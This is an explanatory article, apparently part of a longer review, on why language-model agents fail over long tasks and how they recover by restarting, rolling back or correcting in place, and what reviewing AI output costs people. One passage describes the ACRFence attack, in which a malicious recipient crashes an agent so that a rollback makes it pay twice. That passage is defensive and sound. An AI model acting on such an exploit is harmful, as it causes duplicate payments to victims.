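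The models also became much less consistent. For the same instruction, the gap between a good conversation and a bad one (the 90th and 10th percentiles) averaged about 50 points. Scores in the good conversations fell by only 16%, so a model that gets lost in one conversation may well succeed in another. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to collect everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with that summary.

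Reasoning did not help here, as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the other models. This seems to conflict with what Sinha and colleagues found, probably because the tasks differ. In the running-total task, every turn states exactly what to do, and a model can safely ignore its earlier answers. In a conversation, the model has to combine requirements from many turns, and its own assumptions are mixed in with them. The two reasoning models' answers were also 33% longer, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

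The drop disappeared when the task was translation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translated a German document about as well when each message added two more sentences as when they received the whole document at once. Unlike a new programming requirement, which can change an entire program, a new sentence barely changes the translation of the earlier ones.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that the drop is real but dispute its cause. They blame a gap between what the user means and what the model understands, rather than a lack of ability, and report a method that makes the drop much smaller. Laban and colleagues used simulated users and models released by early 2025, so the effect may differ in size for today's models and real conversations.

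### A million steps without an error

If old turns cause new errors, a system can give the model almost no history. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves. In earlier tests that Meyerson and colleagues cite, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

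Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning, produced one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. For each move, the software sampled answers until one had k more votes than any other.

Suppose there are only two candidate answers, and each vote is correct with probability p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead, and swap every vote in it. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one. Since every winning sequence has a losing partner of this kind, the chance that the correct answer wins is

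p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.9 and k = 3, the odds are 9³ to 1, or 729 to 1, so the correct answer wins 99.9% of the time. This takes about 3.7 votes on average.

One error in 730 steps would still ruin a run of a million. If each vote were right 90% of the time, the winning answer at each step would need a lead of eight votes for a 95% chance of finishing the puzzle. GPT-4.1 mini's usual error rate was nearer 1 in 1,000, and at that rate the formula gives a 35% chance of finishing with a lead of two and 99.9% with a lead of three. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system completed all the moves without an error.

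The formula assumes that votes on the same step are independent, but this was not quite true. On some steps, the model was wrong far more often than usual. To reduce these shared errors, the software discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and generated another. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model had got stuck in a loop.

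This part of the experiment also compared discarding badly formatted answers with repairing them. In preliminary runs, a program had corrected common formatting faults so that the answers could still count. When Meyerson and colleagues applied both rules to the votes from the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps with repair than with discarding. Bad formatting was often a sign of confused reasoning, and fixing the format kept the wrong move. Discarding an answer wasted little work because each answer covered only one move.

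### Why the steps have to be small

Voting becomes impractical when each answer covers many moves, because every move has to be right. At 99% accuracy per move, an answer with 10 moves is correct 90% of the time, one with 100 moves 37% of the time, and one with 1,000 moves 0.004% of the time. Correct answers become too rare to build up a lead in the vote. By the paper's cost formula, handling m moves per call multiplies the total cost by about 1/p^(m−1), where p is the accuracy per move. At 99% accuracy, the cost is 2.7 times as high for 100 moves per call and about 23,000 times as high for 1,000.

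This may explain why voting helped so little when Sinha and colleagues asked a model to add up many numbers in one turn. Taking a majority vote over several answers only slightly increased how many numbers the model could handle. Each answer covered the whole turn, so a single mistake anywhere made it wrong.

The steps also have to be separable. The Towers of Hanoi suits the method because a short list of disk positions contains everything the next call needs. As with majority voting, the answers have to be easy to compare, and the right one has to be the most common. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.

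Most software work lacks these properties. Two correct functions can look very different, and a poor design decision may not show until much later. An agent must also break the project into single steps, and it can make mistakes in doing so. Meyerson and colleagues had promising early results with agents that worked out for themselves how to split up the multiplication of large numbers, but they leave open which important tasks can be divided this way.

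### How agents complete longer tasks

Agents now finish long tasks that nobody has divided into steps for them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

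A falling error rate can account for a large part of such growth. In the simple model, the number of steps that an agent completes with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Chance that a step is correct | Steps completed half of the time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Sinha and colleagues point out that short tests hide this effect. In their experiment, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If any single error made the final total wrong, their error rates per addition would be about 1 in 9,800, 1 in 1,900 and 1 in 540. All three models would score above 99.8% on a test of single additions.

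Recovery keeps the share of runs on course from falling toward zero. Let b be the chance that a step takes a sound run off course, and a the chance that a step brings a faulty run back. The share on course then settles at a/(a + b), as it did for repeated revision. With b = 0.01 and a = 0.2, about 95% of runs are on course after both 100 and 1,000 steps. Without recovery, the figures would be 37% and 0.004%. If a is only 0.05, the share settles at 83%, but cutting b to 0.001 would raise it to 98%, so an agent with weak recovery still gains a lot from making fewer mistakes.

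METR's measure doesn't separate the two effects, because a run that recovers from ten errors counts the same as one that makes none. Some evidence suggests that length alone doesn't determine difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that, among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. If each minute carried the same risk of a fatal error, a model that completed 98% of two-minute tasks would complete only 74% of 30-minute ones. Recovery from errors could explain why difficulty barely rises over this range, but so could differences in the kinds of task at each length.

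The horizon estimates are rough. In January 2026, METR had only 31 tasks that it estimated would take people eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

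Performance on everyday work seems considerably worse. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal use. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models in METR's latest tests still fell short of people on open-ended work that required judgement.

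Weak recovery may be part of the reason. An agent can see from a failing test that it has made a mistake, but it often gets no such signal when it has chosen a poor research question or misread a request. If the agent never notices its errors, a is zero and the chance of success is again p^n.

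## After an agent fails, should it restart, roll back or correct itself in place?

A failed agent leaves behind a conversation, a set of files and sometimes changes in the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut the conversation back to an earlier point but can only partly restore the world. Restarting, rolling back and correcting in place each handle what the agent left behind differently.

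| Option | Conversation | Files | Messages, payments and other outside effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Starts again, sometimes with a note | Return to their original state | Remain |
| Rollback | Returns to the saved point, sometimes with a note | Return to the saved point | Remain |
| Correction in place | Continues | Stay as they are until the agent changes them | Remain, though the agent can try to offset them |

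Suppose an agent has to buy a train ticket to Leeds for 14 May and email the itinerary to a colleague. It compares fares on several websites and saves the results in a file. Then it selects 15 May in the booking form, pays and sends the email.

If a check catches the wrong date before the payment, all three options can work. A restart repeats the whole fare search. Rolling back to the end of the search keeps the file, but the agent has to fill in the form again. Correcting in place means changing the date in the open form. This takes the least work, but the agent must also notice that it chose the train from the wrong day's timetable.

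If the check comes after the payment, neither a restart nor a rollback returns the money. After either one, the agent would buy a second ticket while the first booking still stands. Someone has to cancel the first booking, and the railway may refuse a refund. A second email can correct the itinerary, but the colleague may already have booked a hotel. If the first email contained private information, a later message cannot undo the disclosure. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) also does not count a restored local file as proof that a disclosure has been undone.

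### How a rollback can pay twice

An ordinary program that retries a payment can send the same reference number again, which lets the bank recognise the duplicate, but a language model may write a new number. *ACRFence* (2026) describes how a dishonest recipient could exploit this. The agent transfers the money, then asks the recipient's server to confirm receipt. The server sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent, and the software restores the agent to its state before the transfer. The variation between samples that makes resampling useful elsewhere now leads the model to write a different reference number, so the bank accepts a second payment.

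*ACRFence* surveys 12 major agent frameworks and finds that none guarantees an action takes effect exactly once. It proposes a log of irreversible actions, which the software checks after restoring a saved state. The log protects only against repeating actions that have been identified as irreversible.

Other systems rely on compensation, which means taking actions to offset earlier ones, as Randell and colleagues described in 1978. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems. SagaLLM prepares an offsetting action for each step in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate agent to undo. But compensation can fail, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes, and the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that very few systems can undo an outside effect such as a payment or a deletion. It is therefore best to check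 an agent's work before it takes such an action.

### Rewinding compared with carrying on

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared all three options. Its software saves the conversation and the working files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks a saved point and writes a memo about what it has learned. The software then restores the files and the conversation to that point and adds the memo.

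On the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents that could rewind solved 83.1%, agents that continued from the failed state solved 78.7%, and agents that restarted with notes on their earlier attempts solved 70.8%. Rewinding solved only four more tasks than continuing. The gap was much wider on 82 longer engineering tasks that the researchers built themselves, where rewinding raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Many of those tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, such as dropping a database column, so they suit a system that saves every state.

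In one task, an agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed and had to stay unchanged. The agent repaired the library but ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six.

- The continuing agent made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals.
- The restarting agent recovered the originals each time but lost its finished repairs, and none of its 26 attempts met every requirement.
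- The rewinding agent returned to the moment before the cataloguing, kept the repairs, changed the setting and met all ten requirements.

Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time.

| What the rewind included | Success rate on the 82 tasks |
|---|---|
| Files, conversation and memo | 87.8% |
| Files and memo | 65.9% |
| Files and conversation | 51.2% |
| Conversation and memo | 43.9% |
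| No rewind (continuing) | 62.2% |

Rewinding the conversation without the files was worse than not rewinding at all, probably because the conversation no longer matched the actual files. Rewinding without a memo was also worse. The main experiments used greedy decoding, so without a memo the agent would tend to repeat the same choice. Random sampling might have provided some of the variety that the memo did.

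The strategies had no common token limit, and a run ended only when the agent succeeded or failed the same requirement five times in a row. In a more controlled test, Zhuang and colleagues made identical copies of 50 runs that had failed in this way. Rewinding rescued 30% and continuing rescued 8%. This sample favours rewinding because continuing had already failed in every case.

Rolling back too often can worsen an agent's performance. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested an older method, GA-Rollback, with three models on three benchmarks. In seven of the nine combinations, it did worse than an agent with no recovery method. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, it rolled back about three times per task. The paper's own method rolled back about once per task and beat the plain agent in all nine combinations.

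The method looks for the latest saved point unaffected by the cause of the failure, so that the agent keeps as much finished work as possible. It also carries lessons forward, but only those that are still true after the rollback. For example, the agent can remember that the thermometer is in the kitchen, but not that it is holding the thermometer. With DeepSeek-V3 on ScienceWorld, the plain agent succeeded in 67.9% of tasks. Rollback alone raised this to 69.4%, lessons alone to 70.5%, and the two together to 76.8%.

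### Was it repair or luck?

An agent that fails and then succeeds on a second run may just have been luckier. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate repair from luck by holding the early part of a run fixed. They gave 200 web tasks to each of three multi-agent systems (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One), and 536 of the 600 runs failed.

Their software had recorded every exposed model response and tool result. To replay a run, it starts the system again and supplies the recorded responses, checking that each request matches the original. At a chosen step, it stops supplying them and lets the model and tools respond live. Any change in the outcome must come from that step or a later one.

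The study compared complete reruns with interventions at a single step. In a guided intervention, rules flag steps that break a stated requirement, repeat earlier actions, continue despite an unresolved error or contradict the agent's plan. A language model then confirms or rejects each flag. The software replays the run up to the first step that scores above a threshold, then prompts the agent to reconsider, describing the symptom and the evidence for it.

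| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired | Recorded API calls per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided intervention at a suspicious step | 1 | 108 (20.15%) | 12 |
| Complete rerun | 3 | 37 (6.90%) | 28 |
| Rerun with self-reflection | 3 | 23 (4.29%) | 40 |
| Rerun with a critic's advice | 3 | 20 (3.73%) | 44 |
| Intervention at a random step | 1 | 20 (3.73%) | 41 |
| Intervention at the last step | 1 | 7 (1.31%) | 102 |

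Reflection and criticism prompts did no better than a plain rerun, but both included only the failed final answer, so the agents had no record of the steps that led to it.

Successful runs were also hard to reproduce. Luan and colleagues repeated each of 54 successful runs three times. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs had at least one failed repeat. This happened even at temperature zero, because hosted models and live websites can still respond differently. In one repeat, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had answered in the original run.

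An evaluator can also accept an answer that the evidence doesn't support. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but the pages they extracted lacked the necessary data. Agents that used reflection or criticism said they could not determine the rate. An agent that was simply rerun answered 30%, while admitting that it relied on general historical patterns. The evaluator accepted this guess, and the benchmark counted it as a repair while counting the two honest replies as failures.

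### How far the result reaches

The guided intervention did best on all three systems, but every run used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at temperature zero. That temperature probably puts plain reruns at a disadvantage, because they depend on variety. The guided intervention both chose the step and described the problem, while the random and last-step interventions came with only a general request to check the step. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from choosing the step and how much from describing the problem.

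The budgets are uneven too. The single guided interventions used 1,328 recorded API calls in total, while the sets of three reruns used 1,021. The rerun figure is oddly low, because the reruns must have included about 1,500 attempts, which leaves less than one recorded call for each. Either some calls went unrecorded or many attempts ended almost at once. The rerun prompts also required only a final answer and a note on what evidence would be needed, which may have discouraged the agents from doing the web work. A proper restart might therefore repair more than 6.90%.

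Replay also falls short on the 70 of the 200 tasks that change a website. For example, replaying a recorded message that an order went through doesn't recreate the order. Luan and colleagues kept these tasks in the results, so some agents may have continued from a state the website was no longer in.

The winning method combines repair and regeneration. It corrects one decision, keeps the steps before it and regenerates everything after it. In a separate test of how reliably replay reproduced failures, 71% of the replays kept only two or three steps. If the guided interventions began about as early, many were close to a restart with a specific note. The result is strong evidence against restarting these agents without information, but weak evidence against regenerating most of a run.

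### What the agent needs to hear

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) kept the rollback point fixed and varied the message the agent received after the rollback. Small models gathered figures with tools and reported a total. Simple tests recalculated the total from the tool results and checked whether the agent had made every required call. For 55 wrong runs, the software returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step and let it continue with one of several messages.

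| Message after the rollback | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| None (plain resampling) | 16% |
| A request to check the work again | 36% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| The details of the error, with figures | 36% |
| The details and an instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

After a statistical correction for testing several messages, only the one naming the failed check clearly beat plain resampling. The detailed messages recovered no more runs than the general request, even though nearly half of them contained the correct total. Much of the benefit may therefore come from any prompt to recheck, rather than from the answer itself. That would fit Aphale and Singh's finding that notes from unrelated failures helped their robot as much as matching ones. With 55 runs, the differences between the messages are too uncertain to rank them.

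Across all 120 runs, rolling back and telling the agent which check had failed raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. This broke no correct runs because the checks raised no false alarms. Retrying can't help when a tool is broken, since the agent gets the same bad result again. Dubey's system passes those cases on instead of retrying them indefinitely.

### Correcting without going back

In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) left the agent's state as it was and guided its next step. They copied 200 runs when their software detected a problem, such as a loop or an unsupported claim. In each pair, one copy received guidance and the other continued without it. The agent got past the immediate problem in 60.5% of the guided copies and 33.5% of the others. The final score was higher with guidance in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and equal in 101, so getting past the immediate problem often made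 no difference to the outcome.

Recovery rates depended on the kind of failure. Across the four benchmarks, the system repaired 92.6% of invalid actions, 70.2% of reasoning errors and 64.0% of stalls. On software projects, it repaired only 34.0% of stalls. Invalid actions are the easiest to repair because the environment rejects them, so the agent learns of the error at once and has nothing to undo. The system itself judged whether the other recoveries had succeeded, and human reviewers agreed with it 81.8% of the time.

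Unneeded help also did harm on a simulated shopping site. Intervening without first checking whether the agent needed help lowered its average score from 0.170 to 0.136.

In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) found that agents recovered much less often after malformed tool calls, completing between 3.3% and 25.9% of the affected tasks, depending on the model. Of those that recovered, some noticed that their action had changed nothing, while others compared the call with the tool's required format and rewrote it. Agents never recovered after the model had repeated a single token up to its limit, because the test software then ended the run.

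Rubey and colleagues caused these errors by flipping two bits in one of the model's stored weights. The damage persisted through every later call, so the faulty model had to correct its own errors. They also counted a recovery only if the agent finished the whole task, while the 92.6% in *Sentry* includes any case where the environment accepted the corrected action.

### Many agents, or one that revises?

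A user can run several agents and keep the best result instead of rescuing one that failed. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three models five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The attempts were either independent or sequential, and each sequential attempt after the first began with a summary of the previous one. Every attempt ran in a fresh copy of the working environment, so the sequential version was a restart with notes rather than a correction in place.

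| Feedback available | One attempt | Five independent attempts | Five sequential attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test results | 68.2% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Test results | 67.6% | 82.0% | 87.1% |

Without test results, the model chose among the independent attempts, while the sequential agent submitted its last one. GPT-5.4 scored 73.0% with sequential attempts, below the 75.3% it scored with a single attempt. With test results, a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed, and sequential attempts did better than independent ones for all three models. Feedback that an attempt had failed made its record useful to the next one. But the same tests supplied the feedback and graded the result, which inflates these scores.

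In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used up to 100 agents on 12 tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips. Software scored every submission, and each agent could keep improving its work for 12 hours. On the one task where they varied the time, the average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. Running twice as many agents for six hours each gave a better result for the same total agent-hours.

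Agents that shared notes did better still. The researchers formed teams of ten, whose members posted their findings on a common forum, and kept the best team's result. Ten such teams beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks.

If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of N independent samples is

μ + σa_N,

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and a_N is the expected highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. On a task that involved classifying points in a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8. Teams averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. Since a_100 is about 2.51 and a_10 about 1.54, the expected best scores are

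- 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 ≈ 81.7 for 100 agents
- 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 ≈ 92.1 for ten teams.

The formula predicts a lead of about 13% for the teams, and the measured lead was 17%. Grouping the agents reduces variety somewhat but raises the average by much more.

Wang, Chen and colleagues found that one team of 100 agents did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where they compared the two, though they ran only one to five teams of each larger size. Team members copied one another's best solutions, often within minutes, which helps a small group but draws a large one towards a single approach. The best arrangement let agents revise solutions within their teams but kept the teams independent. Similarly, Olausson and colleagues got better results from repairing several drafts once each than from repairing one draft many times. Using separate teams requires a reliable score to pick the winner.

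### Why agents differ from short programs

Blind resampling often beat repair on short programs written by small models, where starting again wastes little work. Restarting an agent can waste much more. Suppose a task has ten stages, each with a 90% chance of success, and the agent fails at the last one. A restart has a 0.9^10, or 35%, chance of success, while a rollback to the start of the last stage has a 90% chance. The rollback loses this advantage if the mistake happened at stage two and nobody noticed until stage ten.

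Zhuang and colleagues found some evidence for this effect of length. Rewinding's lead was modest on the tasks with the shortest runs and much larger on the rest.

The record of a failed run is also more useful than a failed program. Besides the mistake, it may show which page holds the data or which command destroys a file. An agent that starts over has to rediscover these facts. Many of the agent tasks were also hard for the systems that attempted them. Only 64 of Luan and colleagues' 600 initial runs succeeded, so a fresh attempt was easy to beat.

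Restarting still makes sense when the agent has misunderstood the task from the beginning, as in the conversations Laban and colleagues studied. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends restarting once corrections no longer change how the agent interprets the task. If the agent has already bought the ticket to Leeds, the new prompt has to mention it, or the agent may buy a second one.

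## What does each strategy cost the people who check the work?

When Ye and colleagues had an agent retry a failed bug fix, each retry cost about two cents. Twenty minutes of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour costs about $17, roughly the same as 800 retries. If a person has to approve the result, the strategy that takes less of their time is usually cheaper, even if it uses far more tokens.

### Counting the reviewer's minutes

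A person who deals with a faulty output may have to read it, diagnose the fault, correct it and recheck the result. Regeneration requires only the reading, but the person may have to read several drafts. Patching requires the other three steps, on a draft the person has already read.

Suppose a reviewer has just rejected a draft. Reading a fresh one takes 20 minutes, and half of all drafts are acceptable. The reviewer has to read two fresh drafts on average to find an acceptable one, so regeneration takes 40 minutes. Patching the rejected draft takes 30 minutes, with 15 for diagnosis, 10 for correction and 5 for rechecking.

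Now suppose that tests remove four in five bad drafts, and no good ones, before the reviewer sees anything. Out of ten drafts, five good ones and one bad one get through. The reviewer reads six drafts for every five acceptable ones, and regeneration falls to 1.2 × 20 = 24 minutes. In general, the average cost of regeneration is

R × (1 + f(1 − p)/p),

where R is the time it takes to read a draft, p is the share of drafts that are acceptable, and f is the tests' false-positive rate, here the share of bad drafts they let through.

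Small changes to the example reverse the result again:

| Situation | Regeneration | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 40 min | 30 min |
| Tests remove four in five bad drafts | 24 min | 30 min |
| Weak filter: tests remove one in five | 36 min | 30 min |
| Large output: reading takes 60 minutes and diagnosis 30, with the good tests | 72 min | 45 min |
| Small fault: 2 minutes to diagnose, 1 to correct, 5 to recheck, with the good tests | 24 min | 8 min |

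With the original times, regeneration takes less reviewer time than patching only if the tests remove more than half of the bad drafts. Even with perfect tests, a reviewer still has to read one full draft, which takes 20 minutes, so a patch that takes less time than that is faster.

The example overstates the review time for regeneration, because a reviewer can often reject a bad draft quickly. If a rejection takes 5 minutes instead of 20, regeneration without tests comes to 25 minutes, not 40. The example also assumes that every patch works. If one in four fails and the reviewer has to repeat all three steps, patching averages 40 minutes. However, if the model misreads the request every time, regeneration will never produce an acceptable draft, and the reviewer could read many before noticing.

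The reviewer can also diagnose the flaw and let the model correct it. Olausson and colleagues found that human explanations made GPT-4's repairs more successful, but the reviewer then has to check a correction they didn't write.

### How long an agent's code takes to fix

METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives rough figures for patching, based on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR then read 15 of the agent's pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and judged none ready to merge.

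METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make each of the 15 pull requests ready to merge. The average was 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took, and about 48 minutes for the 11 that had failed. All four of the passing pull requests lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke formatting or similar rules. Only one had a fault in its main functionality.

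These are subjective estimates rather than measured times, and METR calls them very rough. The people who made them hadn't written the original code, and they could compare each pull request with a correct solution, which makes diagnosis much easier. Both projects also have stricter standards than many others.

Regenerating from the same prompt would have been a poor strategy here. When none of 15 outputs is acceptable, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be as high as 18%, but even then a reviewer would read five or six drafts, on average, for each acceptable one. A better prompt might improve this rate. Missing documentation is a predictable fault, and one added line in the prompt could prevent it in every later draft.

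Some software engineers expect patching to cost far more. Berry's *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software* starts from older data on human projects, where correcting a mistaken requirement during programming cost about ten times as much as writing that code correctly. At that ratio, correcting 10% of a program costs about as much as writing the whole program, which doubles the total. Berry concludes that teams should throw out such code, finish working out the requirements and start again. He expects AI code to be even more expensive to correct because the person has to study unfamiliar code before finding the fault.

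Berry offers this as a hypothesis. METR's estimates are evidence against it, since even the pull requests that failed their tests needed less time to fix than the original work had taken. The tenfold figure also comes from mistakes about what the customer wanted, which are much bigger problems than a missing page of documentation. The argument is more convincing when the model has misread the request.

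### How often maintainers accept the code

In METR's later study, four maintainers said they would reject about half of the patches that had passed the tests, which gives an acceptance rate of about 50% for the model above. The study covered 95 issues in three projects. Most were small, and the developers' own fixes changed about 17 lines on average. At a 50% acceptance rate, a maintainer reads two patches for each one accepted, so these patches are still in the first row of the table even after passing the tests.

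The 50% figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. Someone who submits a patch faces the unadjusted rate, which was between a third and a half, so they would need two or three submissions on average to get one accepted. The rate for current agents is probably higher.

The human work that remains can be large relative to the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when its work was judged by tests, but on tasks that take about 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers. Both numbers are imprecise, but METR considers the gap well established.

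### What developers do with AI output

Unlike those two studies, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial for METR, timed people at work. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A virtual coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task, and tasks took 19% longer when they could.

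The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the outputs they generated with Cursor, the main AI coding tool in the trial. After rejecting one, they sometimes tried a different prompt and sometimes gave up and reverted the changes. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding everything and writing the code by hand. Accepted outputs needed work too. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line, all of them said they had to modify AI code, and 56% said they often made major changes to clean it up.

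Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the developers' time on 44 tasks with usable screen recordings, or roughly 11 minutes of a two-hour task. Waiting for output took another 4%. The trial compared work with and without AI, so it can't show whether the developers would have saved time by repairing more outputs and regenerating fewer. They spent time on both, reading many outputs that they then threw away and editing most of those they kept.

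The 19% figure is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers using newer tools. With AI, ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks (uncertainty range: 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. Others ran several agents at once, which made their time on any one task hard to measure. METR believes developers now gain more from AI than they did in early 2025 and the new estimates probably understate the gain.

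### When reviewers run short of time

Writing code faster can create more work for the people who review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that set out to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

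Reviewers responded by looking less closely. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews filled much of the gap. Adjusted for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month. That time includes waiting, so it doesn't mean reviewers put in 20% more effort.

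The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but weaker evidence against faults that take longer to appear. The results come from one company that was unusually keen on AI, and the comparison of labelled pull requests shows only a correlation.

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found a similar pattern. AI-generated changes drew 1.92 times as many discussions that had to be resolved before merging, and 1.39 times as many comments, as human-written changes. Developers reverted the AI-generated changes less often after release. Reviewers may have done extra work to catch the faults in time.

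Even a helpful repair can give reviewers more to check. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes an AI system that writes patches in response to reviewers' comments on their colleagues' code. In a randomised trial, reviewers felt responsible for checking the AI's patch as well as the colleague's code. Total review time rose by 3.0%, though the rise could be due to chance. In a second trial, the software collapsed the patch for reviewers and showed it in full only to the code's author, and review took no longer than usual.

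### Evidence from translators

Translators have tested patching more thoroughly than programmers have. They call it post-editing: a person corrects a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch.

For *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, Green, Heer and Manning (2013) hired 48 translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German. Each translated 27 English sentences, some unaided and some starting from a Google Translate draft. Post-editing the drafts took less time in all three languages. Paid raters who compared the translations in pairs also judged the post-edited ones better.

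Later experiments used better systems, but the gains varied greatly. In *DivEMT* (2022), Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues had 18 professionals translate into six languages with Google Translate and the open model mBART-50. *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019) tested translators of banking and finance texts, and *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) looked at differences between individuals.

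| Experiment | Compared with | Change in speed from post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| Sarti and colleagues, Google Translate | Translating from scratch | +32% (Vietnamese) to +119% (Dutch) |
| Sarti and colleagues, mBART-50 | Translating from scratch | +10% (Arabic) to +95% (Italian) |
| *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* | Reusing stored human translations | +60% (German to French), +9% (German to Italian) |
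| *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* | Translating from scratch | +172% overall, −7% to +410% by translator |

In some experiments, post-editing saved little or no time. Jia, Carl and Wang tested 30 translation students working from English into Chinese and found that post-editing was significantly faster only for specialised texts. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) found that professionals post-edited into Czech about as fast as they translated from scratch, according to Sarti and colleagues.

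Drafts can be worth keeping even when nearly all of them need changes. Sarti and colleagues' translators left only about 3% of Google's Ukrainian and Vietnamese sentences unedited, yet working from the drafts raised their typical speed by 71% for Ukrainian and 32% for Vietnamese. If they had instead regenerated each sentence until it needed no edits, with the same 3% chance each time, they would have read more than 30 drafts per sentence on average. Most readers wouldn't need so strict a standard, but the example shows why repair is a good fit when almost every draft has some small fault.

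A machine can also repair the draft before a person sees it. In *Computer Assisted Translation with Neural Quality Estimation and Automatic Post-Editing* (2020), translators who received automatically corrected drafts of 100 sentences finished 26.3% sooner than those who received the original drafts. Only six translators took part, split into two groups, so differences between them could account for some of the gap.

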